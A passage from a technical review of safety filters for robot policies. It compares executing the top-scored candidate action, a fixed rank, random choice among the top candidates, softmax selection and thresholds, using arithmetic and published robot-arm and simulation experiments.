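Both results are correct because Lemma 1 applies to a single pool, while the other result averages over pools. In a single pool, the candidate at rank 10 may happen to be the one with the enormous error, and Lemma 1 must cover that case. But the scorer gives an action the same score in every pool, so its errors are tied to particular actions rather than to a rank. If the robot could face the same state many times with fresh pools, rank 10 would fall on many different actions, mostly between the 70th and 90th percentiles, and one badly overrated action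 among them would do limited harm on average. Rank 1 would keep falling on actions in the top few per cent, so averaging helps it less.

The averaged bound is the relevant one for an engineer choosing k in advance, but it limits only the average loss, so the robot can still execute a badly misjudged action at any single step.

#### A fixed rank against a random choice among the top ten

The table compares three selection rules for a pool of 50. The predicted gain is measured in standard deviations of the score and again assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

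| Rule | Mean percentile | Predicted gain | Executes a top-1% action | s within one pool | s averaged over pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 98% | 2.25 | 39% | 7 | 4.9 |
| k = 10 | 80% | 0.87 | almost never | 7 | 2.0 |
| Random among the top 10 | 89% | 1.37 | 5% | 2 | 1.8 |

By the standard of Lemma 1, the random choice is simply better than rank 10. It has a larger predicted gain and a smaller $s$, whichever reference one uses. (Quantilizers are built on the same idea of choosing at random among good options.)

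Rank 10 doesn't clearly beat rank 1 by this standard either. Return to the earlier example in which true safety and the scoring error both had a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the standard deviation of the score about 0.14. The averaged bound then gives these worst cases:

- With k = 1, the predicted gain is 0.32 and the error could take away 0.49, so the true gain could be as low as −0.17.
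- With k = 10, the predicted gain is 0.12 and the error could take away 0.20, which leaves −0.08.
- With a random choice among the top ten, the predicted gain is 0.19 and the error could take away 0.18, so a gain of about 0.01 is certain on average.

Rank 10 has a milder worst case than rank 1 here, but neither guarantees any improvement over the unfiltered policy. If the scorer were accurate enough for either rank to guarantee an improvement, rank 1 would guarantee a larger one. Outside the worst case, with the independent bell-curve errors the example originally assumed, both ranks improve on the unfiltered policy, and rank 1 improves on it more.

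So the case for a fixed rank depends on what kind of errors the scorer makes. The error that does the most damage at k = 1 is overrating the highest-scoring actions, which is what we would expect if unfamiliar actions rise to the top. To do the most damage at k = 10, a scorer would have to overrate actions between roughly the 69th and 91st percentiles while underrating those above and below. It's hard to think of a reason why a scorer would do that, although overrated actions could still reach rank 10 in a state where the policy proposes many of them.

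If the large errors are confined to the top 1 per cent, taking the 10th-ranked action avoids them almost completely, while choosing at random among the top ten still executes actions with these errors five times as often as the unfiltered policy. If an engineer doesn't know where the errors are, the random choice is safer.

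## The robot experiment behind the one-in-five rule

We can't work out where a real scorer goes wrong by arithmetic alone. Jang and colleagues tried five values of k in the robot-arm experiment with almonds, and their advice to set k to about n/5 comes only from those trials.

### The arm and its recordings

The UR3 arm uses two colour cameras, one on its wrist and one on a separate mount overlooking the workspace. DINOv2, a pretrained image model, condenses each camera's current frame into 384 numbers. Jang and colleagues add seven numbers for the position and orientation of the arm's tip and one for the gripper, so the state has 2 × 384 + 7 + 1 = 776 numbers. (Elsewhere in the paper they mention joint angles instead of the tip's position, but a UR3 has six joints, which would make the total 775.) The state describes only the current moment, so neither the flow-matching policy nor the scorer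 receives any record of what the arm did just before.

For the 353 recorded runs, a person steered the arm with GELLO, a low-cost remote-control device. In 150 of them the almonds reached the pan without a violation. The other 203 ended in a spill or a collision, and Jang and colleagues sort these failures into four types:

- The gripper hits the ground.
- Almonds spill during the lift because the grasp is precarious.
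- Almonds drop on the way to the pan.
- Almonds fall outside the pan during the pour.

Each type of failure has at least 50 runs. Since the total of 203 is barely more than four times 50, Jang and colleagues probably collected failures to meet a quota for each type rather than recording them as they occurred. They say it is crucial for the filter that the recordings cover the likely ways of failing.

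Any spill or collision counts as a violation, so one spilled almond counts as much as an overturned bowl. Jang and colleagues hope to extend the method to risk measures that take severity into account.

The mixture of recordings makes the unfiltered policy easy to improve on, which affects how to read the results. A policy that copied all 353 runs perfectly would fail about 58 per cent of the time. The unfiltered policy's pools probably contain many actions that lead to one of the four failures, and the scorer has learned from dozens of examples of each.

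### Seven conditions, 140 runs

Jang and colleagues tested ranks 1, 10, 25, 40 and 50 in pools of 50. For comparison, they also ran two policies without a filter. The ordinary policy was trained on all 353 recordings, and the other only on the 150 successes. Each condition had 20 trials, for a total of 140 runs.

The paper shows the rates in a bar chart without printed values and describes the pattern in words. Task completion and safety both improved as the rank moved from 50 towards 10, but they did not improve further at rank 1. Rank 10 was the best setting on both measures, and it beat the two unfiltered policies.

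The improvement from rank 50 to rank 10 has better support than the claim about rank 1, which rests on one condition of 20 runs. The improvement rests on four conditions and 80 runs, and four equally good ranks would fall in the right order by chance only about once in 24 experiments. So the score seems to help predict which of the policy's proposals lead to spills.

Jang and colleagues plot the scores for one unfiltered run, in which the score drops before the spill, and one run at rank 10, in which the arm keeps to high-scoring actions, gets a steadier grip and pours. This fits their account of how the filter helps, but they plot only one run of each kind.

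The filtered policy's advantage over the success-only policy is more impressive than its advantage over the ordinary one. Jang and colleagues' explanation is that a policy trained only on successes does not learn the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. But the success-only policy also had fewer than half the recordings, and the missing failures contained useful material, since a run that ended with almonds beside the pan still included a good grasp, lift and carry. Jang and colleagues do not report a test of the success-only policy with the filter added, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the filter.

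### Safe runs that leave the pan empty

The bar chart shows three outcomes. Dark blue marks runs in which the arm poured the almonds safely, and light blue marks runs in which it committed no violation but never finished the task. The remaining runs ended in a spill or a collision. The success rate is the share of runs marked dark blue, and the safety rate also includes those marked light blue. In a hypothetical condition with 14 safe pours, 3 unfinished runs and 3 spills, success would be 70 per cent and safety 85 per cent.

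Jang and colleagues report that rank 10 was best on both safety and success, so the tested ranks do not show a trade-off between the two. Both rates rose from rank 50 to rank 10, as one would expect if spills are the main reason that runs fail. If rank 1 had made the arm safer but too cautious to pour, the blue part of its bar would have grown taller overall while the dark part shrank.

Jang and colleagues did not test ranks 2 to 9, so a trade-off could still exist among them. With one of those ranks, the robot might spill fewer almonds than with rank 10 but finish fewer pours.

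### What twenty trials can settle

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a rank's success rate. In a hypothetical case, one rank succeeds in 16 of 20 runs (80 per cent) and another in 12 (60 per cent). The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range for a true rate when trials are few, is about 58 to 92 per cent for the first rank and 39 to 78 per cent for the second, so the two overlap a good deal.

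Comparing the two counts directly gives little evidence that one rank is better. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples like these, gives a p-value of about 0.30 for 16 successes against 12, meaning that two equally good ranks would produce a gap at least that large about 30 per cent of the time. The lower count would have to fall to 9 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

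Chance could therefore also produce a modest dip at rank 1. If ranks 1 and 10 both had a true success rate of 70 per cent, rank 10 would finish at least three successes ahead in about one experiment in five. A gap of three or four runs between the two bars would thus be weak evidence of a real difference, though a gap of ten would be hard to attribute to chance. Jang and colleagues don't report intervals or a significance test.

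More trials with the same scorer would fix only part of this. Jang and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds in their simulated reinforcement learning experiments, but they do not report doing this for the arm. A scorer trained on the same recordings with a different seed would probably overrate somewhat different actions, and might do better or worse at rank 1. They also do not say how the bowl's starting position varied between trials, or in what order they ran the conditions. If they ran all the trials at one rank together, a change in the lighting could have affected only that rank.

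### How far one in five carries

Jang and colleagues state their advice as a ratio, k ≈ n/5, although they tried only one pool size in one task. Even for that pool size, their experiment locates the best rank only roughly, because they tested no rank between 1 and 10 or between 10 and 25. If performance rises to a single peak and then declines, and the chart orders the tested ranks correctly, the best rank could be anything from 2 to 24, or from n/25 to about n/2.

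The ratio also gives odd results for small pools. With n = 5, it selects rank 1, the choice that Jang and colleagues tell engineers to avoid. In the earlier illustration, 4 per cent of the policy's proposals are overrated and always outrank the others. An engineer who followed the rule would then get an overrated action in about 18 per cent of steps with a pool of 5, about 6 per cent with a pool of 10, and one in 40,000 with a pool of 50.

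The rule probably picks too low a rank in large pools. In this illustration, rank 40 of 500 would give nearly the same protection as rank 10 of 50, because the share of overrated candidates varies less from pool to pool when pools are large. The rule would give rank 100, which means executing lower-scoring actions for almost no extra protection.

The best rank probably depends on the policy too. The almond policy had learned from more failures than successes, so much of its pool may be worth avoiding, and the boundary between good and bad actions may lie fairly high in the ranking. A policy trained on careful demonstrations might propose few dangerous actions. Moving from rank 10 to rank 20 would then reduce safety only a little, so the engineer could skip more of the top-scored actions. If the same policy also proposed fewer strange actions, rank 3 might be enough. An engineer can't tell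 from the almond experiment which of these applies to another robot.

### What could have gone wrong at rank 1

Jang and colleagues attribute the result at rank 1 to out-of-distribution actions, but this is their interpretation, because they do not measure how far the rank-1 actions lay from the demonstrations. On their project page, they describe the top action as "subject to the risk of being out of distribution", which is a weaker claim than saying that the executed actions were out of distribution. The page has videos of the arm at rank 10 and without a filter, but none at rank 1, which might have shown whether the arm lunged, wavered or stalled.

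The interpretation is plausible, given how readily a scorer can overrate movements that it has hardly any data on. Other explanations are possible, though.

The top-ranked actions may have been so cautious that the arm stalled, which would lower their success rate but not their safety. But Jang and colleagues found that rank 10 was also safer, so overcaution can't be the whole explanation unless the safety difference was due to chance or the hesitation itself caused spills. Hesitation could cause spills if, for example, the arm held a badly gripped bowl for longer.

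The arm may also have switched between ways of doing the task, such as grasping the left rim and grasping the right rim. The filter has no memory of its last choice, so it could steer the arm left one moment and right the next, bringing the gripper down in the middle.

But the unfiltered policy has no memory either, and neither does a filter with k = 10. Jumping between grasps can therefore explain the result only if the top-ranked action switches grasps more often than the tenth-ranked one. This can happen if one grasp is rare and its scores vary more. In a made-up pool of 50 candidates, 46 go for the left rim, with scores around 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and four go for the right rim, with scores around 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A right-rim action then ranks first in about half of the steps but tenth in only about 2 per cent of them. With k = 1 the arm would keep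 switching between the rims, while with k = 10 it would go left almost every time. Every action in this example resembles the demonstrations, so the harm comes from the switching.

Another possibility is that a long series of ordinary actions could make the arm drift into unfamiliar states. This is also an out-of-distribution problem, but it involves states rather than actions, so screening individual actions for strangeness might not catch it in time.

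These explanations predict different things about the runs at rank 1:

| Explanation | What the runs would look like | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overrated unfamiliar actions | Spills or collisions soon after an unusual movement | Distance from each executed action to the recorded actions in similar states |
| Overcautious actions | Few violations, many unfinished runs | Time the arm spends almost still |
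| Jumping between grasps | Reversals and hesitation near the bowl | How often consecutive actions aim for different grasps |
| Drift | Ordinary movements, then trouble late in the run | Distance from the current state to the nearest recorded states |
| Chance | No consistent difference from rank 10 | Results of repeated trials, including some with a retrained scorer |

An engineer could make the first of these measurements without running the arm. For each state held back from training, the policy would propose fifty actions and the scorer would rank them. The engineer would then compare how far the first-ranked and tenth-ranked actions are from what demonstrators did in the most similar recorded states. If the first-ranked actions were no farther away than the tenth-ranked ones, the explanation that Jang and colleagues favour would lose much of its support. The comparison would miss problems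 that arise only after the filter has steered the arm into unfamiliar states, so the engineer would also need logs from real runs at rank 1.

Distance alone doesn't show that an action is dangerous, since an unfamiliar lift may be good. To test for danger directly on the arm, the engineer could start many runs from the same grasp, let the filter use rank 1 for one second in half of them and rank 10 in the other half, and then hand control to the same unfiltered policy. More spills in the rank 1 runs would mean that the scorer had overrated the rank 1 actions. If spills were equally common in both halves, drift or stalling over a whole run would be the more likely cause.

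## Other experiments on taking the top-scored action

Other robot studies also use a scorer to choose among a policy's proposals, but unlike the almond experiment, they do not vary the rank of the chosen action. They vary either the pool size, which affects how extreme the top-scored candidate is, or how strongly the robot favours high scores. Because the robot always favours the top-scored candidate most, these studies can show when relying on the top score is dangerous, but not whether the k-th ranked action would have been better.

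Most of the scorers in these studies also measure something other than safety, such as the chance of finishing the task. Only Khattar and colleagues count safety violations.

### A scorer with known errors

Khattar and colleagues deliberately built errors into their scorer, so they knew what the errors were. Their policy is π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They tested it on 60 simulated tasks from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which an arm has to handle objects without touching obstacles or simulated human hands. Every five control steps, the policy proposes up to 75 short action sequences. The scorer runs each sequence in a copy of the simulator and scores it, giving equal weight to avoiding violations and making progress on the task.

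A scorer with an exact copy of the simulator makes no mistakes about those five steps. The imperfect scorers use inaccurate copies. One adds random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, and in the other two the simulated arm responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot always acts in the original simulator. Each row below covers 600 runs.

| Selection | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
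|---|---|---|
| None (one proposal) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, perfect scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best of 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Best of 75, position errors | 44.5% | 9.8% |

Taking the top-scored action helped on average, even with a faulty scorer. Averaged over the three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, about half the gain from a perfect scorer. Violations fell only from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent, about a fifth of the perfect scorer's reduction, so the errors reduced the safety benefit more than the benefit to task completion.

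A larger pool seems to have done harm in some tasks, though the averages don't show it. In the five hardest human-safety tasks, with the arm too strong, safe completion fell from 82 per cent with 30 candidates to 70 per cent with 75, while violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this group after seeing the results. Safe runs fell from 41 to 35 out of 50, and by Fisher's exact test chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. With 18 repetitions of each task instead of ten, safe completion still fell, from 77 to 64 per cent, while the perfect scorer stayed above 80. That is better evidence, though chance would still produce such a gap about one time in ten.

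It isn't clear that overrating caused this drop either. If the larger pool had led the robot to more overrated actions, the predicted reward of the selected actions would probably have risen, but Khattar and colleagues report that it fell too. The easiest obstacle tasks with position errors give a clearer example of overrating. Going from 30 to 75 candidates raised the predicted reward from 0.182 to 0.202, but the same actions' reward in the unspoiled simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe runs fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

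### Missed unsafe choices

A robot that weighs safety against progress can select an action that its scorer correctly predicts is unsafe, if the predicted progress is large enough to outweigh the predicted violation. Khattar and colleagues distinguish this from a *missed unsafe choice*, where the scorer predicts no violation but the selected action causes one. A missed unsafe choice is the closest case in their experiment to the overrated twist.

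To count these choices, they applied a stricter rule to saved decisions from the 40 easier tasks, with position errors in the scorer. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted violation and takes the one with the most predicted progress among the rest, so any unsafe action it selects is one the scorer failed to flag. It selected an unsafe action in 95 decisions when using the first 5 candidates of each pool, and in 161 when using all 75. A larger pool gives the scorer more chances to mistake a dangerous action for a safe one that also makes fast progress.

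The 161 missed choices are roughly 1 per cent of all decisions, since the 400 runs contain at most 40 decisions each. But a run has dozens of decisions, and the number of runs with two or more missed choices also grew with the pool.

Part of the rise from 95 to 161 missed choices may come from 268 decisions, probably made at dangerous moments, that are counted for pools of 75 but not for pools of 5. The count for pools of 5 leaves them out because none of the first five candidates looked safe, while the count for pools of 75 includes every decision because at least one candidate always looked safe. The counts for the two arm errors avoid this problem because they cover nearly the same number of decisions at each pool size. They rose from 17 to 50 with the arm too weak and from 16 to 42 with the arm too strong.

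A stricter safety threshold would not catch the missed unsafe choices, because the scorer predicts no violation at all for them. Jang and colleagues avoid k = 1 because the top-scored action may be outside the scorer's training distribution. The scorer here is a simulator with no training data, so no candidate can be out of distribution for it, yet missed choices still increased with the size of the pool. Out-of-distribution actions are therefore only one possible source of errors at the top of the ranking.

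### Scorers trained on few comparisons

Bakshi and Bose tested learned scorers, which are more like the almond scorer. These scorers learn from pairs of examples, each labeled with which of the two is better. A simulated arm has to open a drawer or slide a plate, and the candidate actions are copies of a cloned policy's action with random noise added.

A single noisy copy earned a return (total reward over the run) of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Selection with a perfect scorer raised these to 898 and 1,111 at every pool size, matching the cloned policy without noise. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, selection from 16 or more candidates did worse than one noisy copy on both tasks, with returns of 530 and 375. On the plate task, even selection from 4 candidates did worse. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat one noisy copy at every pool size.

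Since the candidates and the selection rule stayed the same, the scorer's training determined whether selection helped or hurt. However, the test is lenient in one respect, because adding noise makes the policy's action worse and leaves selection some damage to undo. Even a perfect scorer only restores the cloned policy's original performance.

Bakshi and Bose also varied the strength of selection directly. Their planner draws 256 action sequences and executes a weighted average of them. Gentle selection weights the sequences fairly evenly, while hard selection puts nearly all the weight on the top-scored one. On the drawer task, using a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, the planner earned 707 and opened the drawer in 18 of 20 runs with gentle selection, but earned 504 and opened it in 11 of 20 with hard selection. The cloned policy opened it every time without selection.

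With a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons, hard selection instead raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but it still lowered the return on the plate task from 977 to 319. In a third task, opening a window, harder selection helped no matter how few comparisons the scorer was trained on. Evidently, no number of labels makes taking the top-scored action safe in general.

#### Why a good test score gave no warning

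The natural check for a scorer, testing it on labelled pairs held out from training, may not show how well it rates a planner's proposals. The 500-comparison drawer scorer picked the better of two held-out recordings 88 per cent of the time. But when Bakshi and Bose had it score the planner's own 256 proposals, the correlation between its scores and the true returns was only 0.07. A scorer for a simulated hopping robot had a correlation of 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals.

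The worst result came from a scorer trained on careful human labels. One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer recordings without knowing which was which, and marked 55 pairs as too close to judge. The scorer had the highest held-out accuracy of any they trained, 97 per cent, but with hard selection the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to the pairs that were too close for the person to decide. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard selection opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out the undecided pairs, it never opened the drawer, even though the remaining pairs were all in the correct order. The smaller number of pairs did not cause the failure, because hard selection still succeeded in 6 of 10 runs when they dropped 55 pairs at random.

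The planner's proposals are all variations on one plan, so choosing among them means judging small differences. The same is probably true of fifty lifts that the almond policy proposes from one grasp. A scorer can learn to tell a clean pour from a spill and still rank those fifty lifts poorly.

The recordings of failed runs partly support the out-of-distribution explanation. With the 500-comparison scorer, the arm lifted its hand into a part of the workspace that the data never covered, which is what Jang and colleagues worry about. With the human-label scorer, it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. In the window task, most of the robot's states lay outside the training data even without selection, yet selection helped, so the scorer is not necessarily wrong in unfamiliar situations.

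All of this happened in simulation with small networks, and most settings had only 10 runs.

### The collapse on MolmoAct2

Taking the top-scored action fails most dramatically in *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026), in a comparison of ways to improve VLAs. The paper's scorers estimate how likely an action is to lead to a finished task. Each score is the average of ten networks' estimates minus half their standard deviation. The more the estimates vary, the lower the score, which is a common precaution against overrated actions.

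MolmoAct2, a VLA with 5.5 billion parameters, ran on four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark that changes object positions, appearances and surroundings. The predicted advantage in the last column is the selected candidate's score minus the pool's average.

| Task group | Success, unfiltered | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Predicted advantage, best of 4 → 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
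| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224 → 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218 → 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253 → 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105 → 0.166 |

Kim and colleagues checked for bugs that might explain these numbers, such as accidentally executing the lowest-scored candidate. They confirmed that the filter ranked candidates in the right direction, that it used the same scorer and the same penalty for disagreement as their other methods, and that the candidates were independent samples. The same scorers improved results by about one percentage point when used only to nudge the policy's action in a better direction. Kim and colleagues conclude that nudged actions stay where the scorer has enough data, while selection increasingly favours rare candidates that the scorer overrates.

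Only the falling success rate shows that something is wrong, because the predicted advantage would rise even with a perfect scorer. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.7 times as far above the mean as the best of 4, and the predicted advantage grew by factors of 1.6 to 2.0 in the four task groups.

Rare overrated candidates also do not easily explain a collapse with a pool of just 4. On the undisturbed version of the tasks, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 97.2 per cent of runs without a filter and 8.2 per cent when the filter took the top-scored of 4 actions. Taking the best of 4 can make any action at most four times as common as it is under the policy alone. If one fatal move makes a run fail and every decision carries the same small risk of one, making fatal moves four times as common would lower the success rate from 97.2 to about 89 per cent, far above the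 observed 8.2 per cent.

More likely, the filter kept selecting actions that do little harm once but ruin a run when repeated. Pausing and switching between two ways of grasping an object could be such actions. Repeated small errors could also have carried the arm into states where all the candidates were bad. The success rates can't distinguish these possibilities or rule out a fault that the checks missed.

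The choice of k depends partly on which actions caused the collapse on MolmoAct2. The best of 4 has nearly the same mean percentile as rank 10 of 50, but it occasionally reaches the policy's top 1 per cent. Rank 10 would have avoided the collapse if only those top actions caused it. But the arithmetic suggests that ordinary high-scoring actions were the cause, in which case rank 10 might have collapsed as well.

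The same selection rule barely changed success rates with two other policies. On SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, success rose from 76.6 to 78.0 per cent in one task group and from 89.6 to 90.6 per cent in another, and stayed about level in the remaining two. On π0.5, it rose from 44.0 to 45.6 per cent. These gains are somewhat inflated because Kim and colleagues report results for the pool size that did best in each group. The three policies had different scorers and mostly different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show why MolmoAct2 did so much worse.

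### RoboMonkey's gains, and a change of policy

Scored sampling became popular in robotics because it worked. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) paired OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, with a 7-billion-parameter scorer. The system samples a few actions from OpenVLA, takes a majority vote on whether the gripper should open or close, and fits a bell curve to the proposed movements. It then draws new candidates from that curve and executes the top-scored one.

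Taking the top-scored action raised success on a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions from 14 to 24 runs out of 40 (35 to 60 per cent). In simulated versions of familiar tasks, success rose by 9 percentage points to 47.5 per cent. Kwok and colleagues also trained OpenVLA and the scorer further on a set of long simulated tasks, where OpenVLA then succeeded in 49.8 per cent of runs alone and 56.5 per cent with the scorer.

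The way they trained the scorer probably explains much of this. They sampled actions from a robot policy in recorded situations and, for each pair of samples, labelled the one closer to the demonstrator's action as better. The scorer was therefore trained on the kind of choice it would later make, including many between nearly equally good actions, and learned to prefer actions that resemble demonstrations. They also drew candidates from a bell curve around the policy's own samples, which keeps most candidates near the policy's usual behaviour.

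The scorer needed a lot of training data to make a difference. In simulation, the success rate was 37.5 per cent with the smallest training set, about the same as OpenVLA alone, and rose to 46.3 per cent with the largest. Kwok and colleagues also paired OpenVLA with V-GPS, an older scorer trained in a different way, which did worse in simulation than OpenVLA alone. Taking the top-scored action therefore helped or hurt the same policy on the same tasks, depending on the scorer.

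A year later, some of the same researchers paired the RoboMonkey scorer with π0, a predecessor of π0.5. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the scorer failed to select the best actions, which they attribute to a mismatch with its training data. However, they had also reworded the instructions to make them difficult, so the scorer might have failed on them with OpenVLA too.

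A new scorer, CoVer, did help π0 on the same tasks. It raised success by 16 percentage points on familiar tasks and 31 on unfamiliar ones. CoVer learned which recorded actions go with which images and instructions, and it did not need π0's own proposals as training examples. A scorer can apparently become good at ranking a policy's candidates without having practised on them. (Some of CoVer's gain comes from choosing among rewordings of the instruction as well as among actions, so it doesn't measure top-score selection alone.)

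### Accuracy on the policy's own candidates

In these experiments, taking the top-scored action helped when the scorer could order the candidates that the policy proposed in a given state. Neither the scorer's size nor its accuracy on other data reliably predicted whether it would help. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about accuracy in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 robot scorers and other checks. They argue that a scorer's rate of agreement with human judgments holds only for the kind of robot runs used to measure it.

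Wan and colleagues are less concerned about ranking, which they count among the uses where good average accuracy is enough, because nobody has searched for candidates that fool the scorer and so its errors average out. This reasoning holds for comparing large sets of recordings, but not for a filter that executes one candidate and discards the rest. Choosing the top-scored candidate is itself a search for high scores, and if an error ranks a bad action first, the filter executes that action without averaging out the error.

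The correlation between scores and true quality within a pool of candidates roughly indicates how much selecting by score improves quality. Bakshi and Bose show that the gain from gentle selection is proportional to this correlation, and their measurements are within 6 per cent of the prediction in 11 of 13 settings. If scores and true quality are jointly normal, the top-scored of 50 candidates is on average better than the pool mean by 2.25 times the correlation, measured in standard deviations of true quality. The gain would be about 1.5 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.66, and only about 0.16 at a correlation of 0.07.

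A single correlation for the whole pool can hide errors among the top-scored actions. As selection gets stricter, the robot chooses among fewer of these actions, and Bakshi and Bose prove that the true return keeps rising only while the scores still correlate with it among them.

Choosing a fixed rank helps only when the scorer's errors are concentrated near the top of the ranking. None of these experiments reports accuracy at each rank, so they don't show how common such errors are, or how often a scorer orders the whole pool so badly that the robot would be safer with no filter.

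## Alternatives to a fixed rank

A fixed rank skips the same number of candidates in every state, whether or not the scorer has overrated any of them. Alternatives include randomising the choice, setting a standard that every candidate must meet, correcting the score and letting the robot refuse to act. None of the studies discussed here compares these with a fixed rank, and Jang and colleagues didn't try any of them on the almonds. Comparisons with k = 10 therefore rely on arithmetic and on how each rule works.

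### Random choice among the top candidates

The robot could pick at random from the top ten candidates instead of always taking the tenth. Jessica Taylor proposed this kind of rule in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions (here, the cloned policy's proposals), keeps the top-scoring fraction q, and draws at random from that fraction.

The rule limits harm that the score fails to capture. Let $c(u)$ be any cost of an action that is never negative, such as almonds spilled. Then

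$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[c],$$

because drawing from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as common as before. The bound also holds for a finite pool. If the robot picks among the top ten of 50, each of the 50 draws has at most a one-in-ten chance of being executed, so the expected cost is at most 50/10 = 5 times that of a single draw. An engineer doesn't need to know which actions the scorer has overrated, or even what the cost is.

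Rank 10 has a bound of the same form with a factor of about 7.3, which is the most it can multiply any action's frequency. Among all rules with a limit of 5, choosing at random from the top fifth also has the highest average score, because it puts as much weight on the best-scoring actions as the limit allows.

But the bound is relative to the policy's ordinary behaviour, so it is weak when the policy often fails. The almond policy learned from more failures than successes, so five times its usual rate of spills may be no limit at all. The bound also applies to each choice separately, and filtering may lead the robot to states where the policy's proposals are worse.

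In the earlier illustration, where 4 per cent of proposals are overrated, choosing at random among the top ten leads to an overrated action in 20 per cent of steps. This fivefold increase is the most the bound allows. Always choosing rank 10 leads to an overrated action once in 40,000 steps.

A variant also skips the extreme top, for example by sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles. In a pool of 50, this means choosing at random from ranks 3 to 7. If scores follow a bell curve, the average choice is 1.35 standard deviations above the policy's mean, almost the same as when sampling from the top ten. But the robot executes an action from the policy's top 1 per cent in only about 0.3 per cent of steps, less often than with no filter. In the illustration, it executes an overrated action in about 11 per cent of steps. The narrower band has a weaker guarantee, because it can make an action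 up to ten times as common, instead of five.

### Softmax selection

Softmax selection also chooses at random, but gives higher-scoring candidates a higher probability. Khattar and colleagues tested it in their simulated tasks with pools of 75. Candidate $i$, with score $v_i$, has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta v_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{\beta v_j/\sigma}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within a pool, measured once for each kind of scoring error and then kept fixed. Each additional $\sigma$ of score multiplies a candidate's odds by $e^\beta$. With $\beta = 0$ the robot picks at random from the whole pool, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach top-score selection.

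They tried four values of $\beta$. The table shows the ones they highlight for each kind of scoring error, with 600 runs per condition.

| Scorer's error | Safe completion, top score → softmax | Runs with a violation, top score → softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak, β = 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong, β = 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position errors, β = 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

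No single $\beta$ was best on both measures for every kind of error, and at $\beta = 0.5$ most of the benefit for the two arm errors disappeared. The gains are also uncertain. Chance alone would produce a gap of 4.3 percentage points about one time in seven if the runs are independent, and the best of four settings tends to look somewhat better than it is.

Softmax selection may not have helped by avoiding overrated actions, either. With a perfect scorer, taking the top-scored action led to the fewest violations (4.5 per cent) but only 49.8 per cent safe completion, less than softmax selection achieved with either faulty model of the arm. Top-score selection therefore seems to reduce safe completion even when the scores are accurate, perhaps because the scorer looks only five steps ahead and gives higher scores to quick progress. A softmax run with the perfect scorer would help to separate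 the two effects, but Khattar and colleagues do not report one.

Under this rule, the robot was much more likely to give up progress than safety, and its random choices were mostly among candidates that looked equally safe. A predicted violation lowers a candidate's score by at least 0.1, which is about four times $\sigma$ for the two arm errors. At $\beta$ = 8 or 16, the robot would almost never choose such a candidate over one with the same predicted progress and no predicted violation.

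Unlike a fixed rank, softmax selection depends on the size of the score differences. If all the candidates score nearly the same, softmax picks almost at random and stays close to the policy, whereas rank 10 still picks the tenth. But a large overestimate can dominate the selection. Suppose 49 candidates have the same score and an overrated twist scores $4\sigma$ higher. Even with $\beta$ = 2, the robot executes the twist 98 per cent of the time, whereas with k = 2 it would never execute it.

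An engineer could apply the softmax to the logarithm of EigenSafe's score $\psi$, which gives each candidate a probability proportional to $\psi^\beta$. Doubling every score would then leave these probabilities unchanged, which suits a score for which only the ratios are meaningful.

### Thresholds

A rank compares candidates with each other, while a threshold compares each candidate with a fixed standard. Suppose the arm has a poor grip and only 10 per cent of the policy's proposals are safe. A pool of 50 contains five safe candidates on average, and 99.5 per cent of such pools contain at least one. A threshold filter with accurate scores would execute a safe candidate whenever the pool contained one. The tenth-ranked candidate is safe only if the pool contains at least ten safe candidates, which happens about 2.5 per cent of the time.

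When all fifty candidates are safe, a threshold filter can leave the policy's proposed action unchanged, whereas choosing the tenth-ranked candidate still changes the policy's behaviour unnecessarily.

A threshold can keep the filter from favoring overrated actions, but it doesn't remove them. A sharp twist overrated at 0.93, for example, still passes a threshold of 0.6. How common overrated actions become depends on how the filter chooses among the candidates that pass. If the robot executes the first candidate that passes, and half of all proposals pass, an overrated action becomes at most twice as common as under the unfiltered policy.

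#### Taking the nearest passing action

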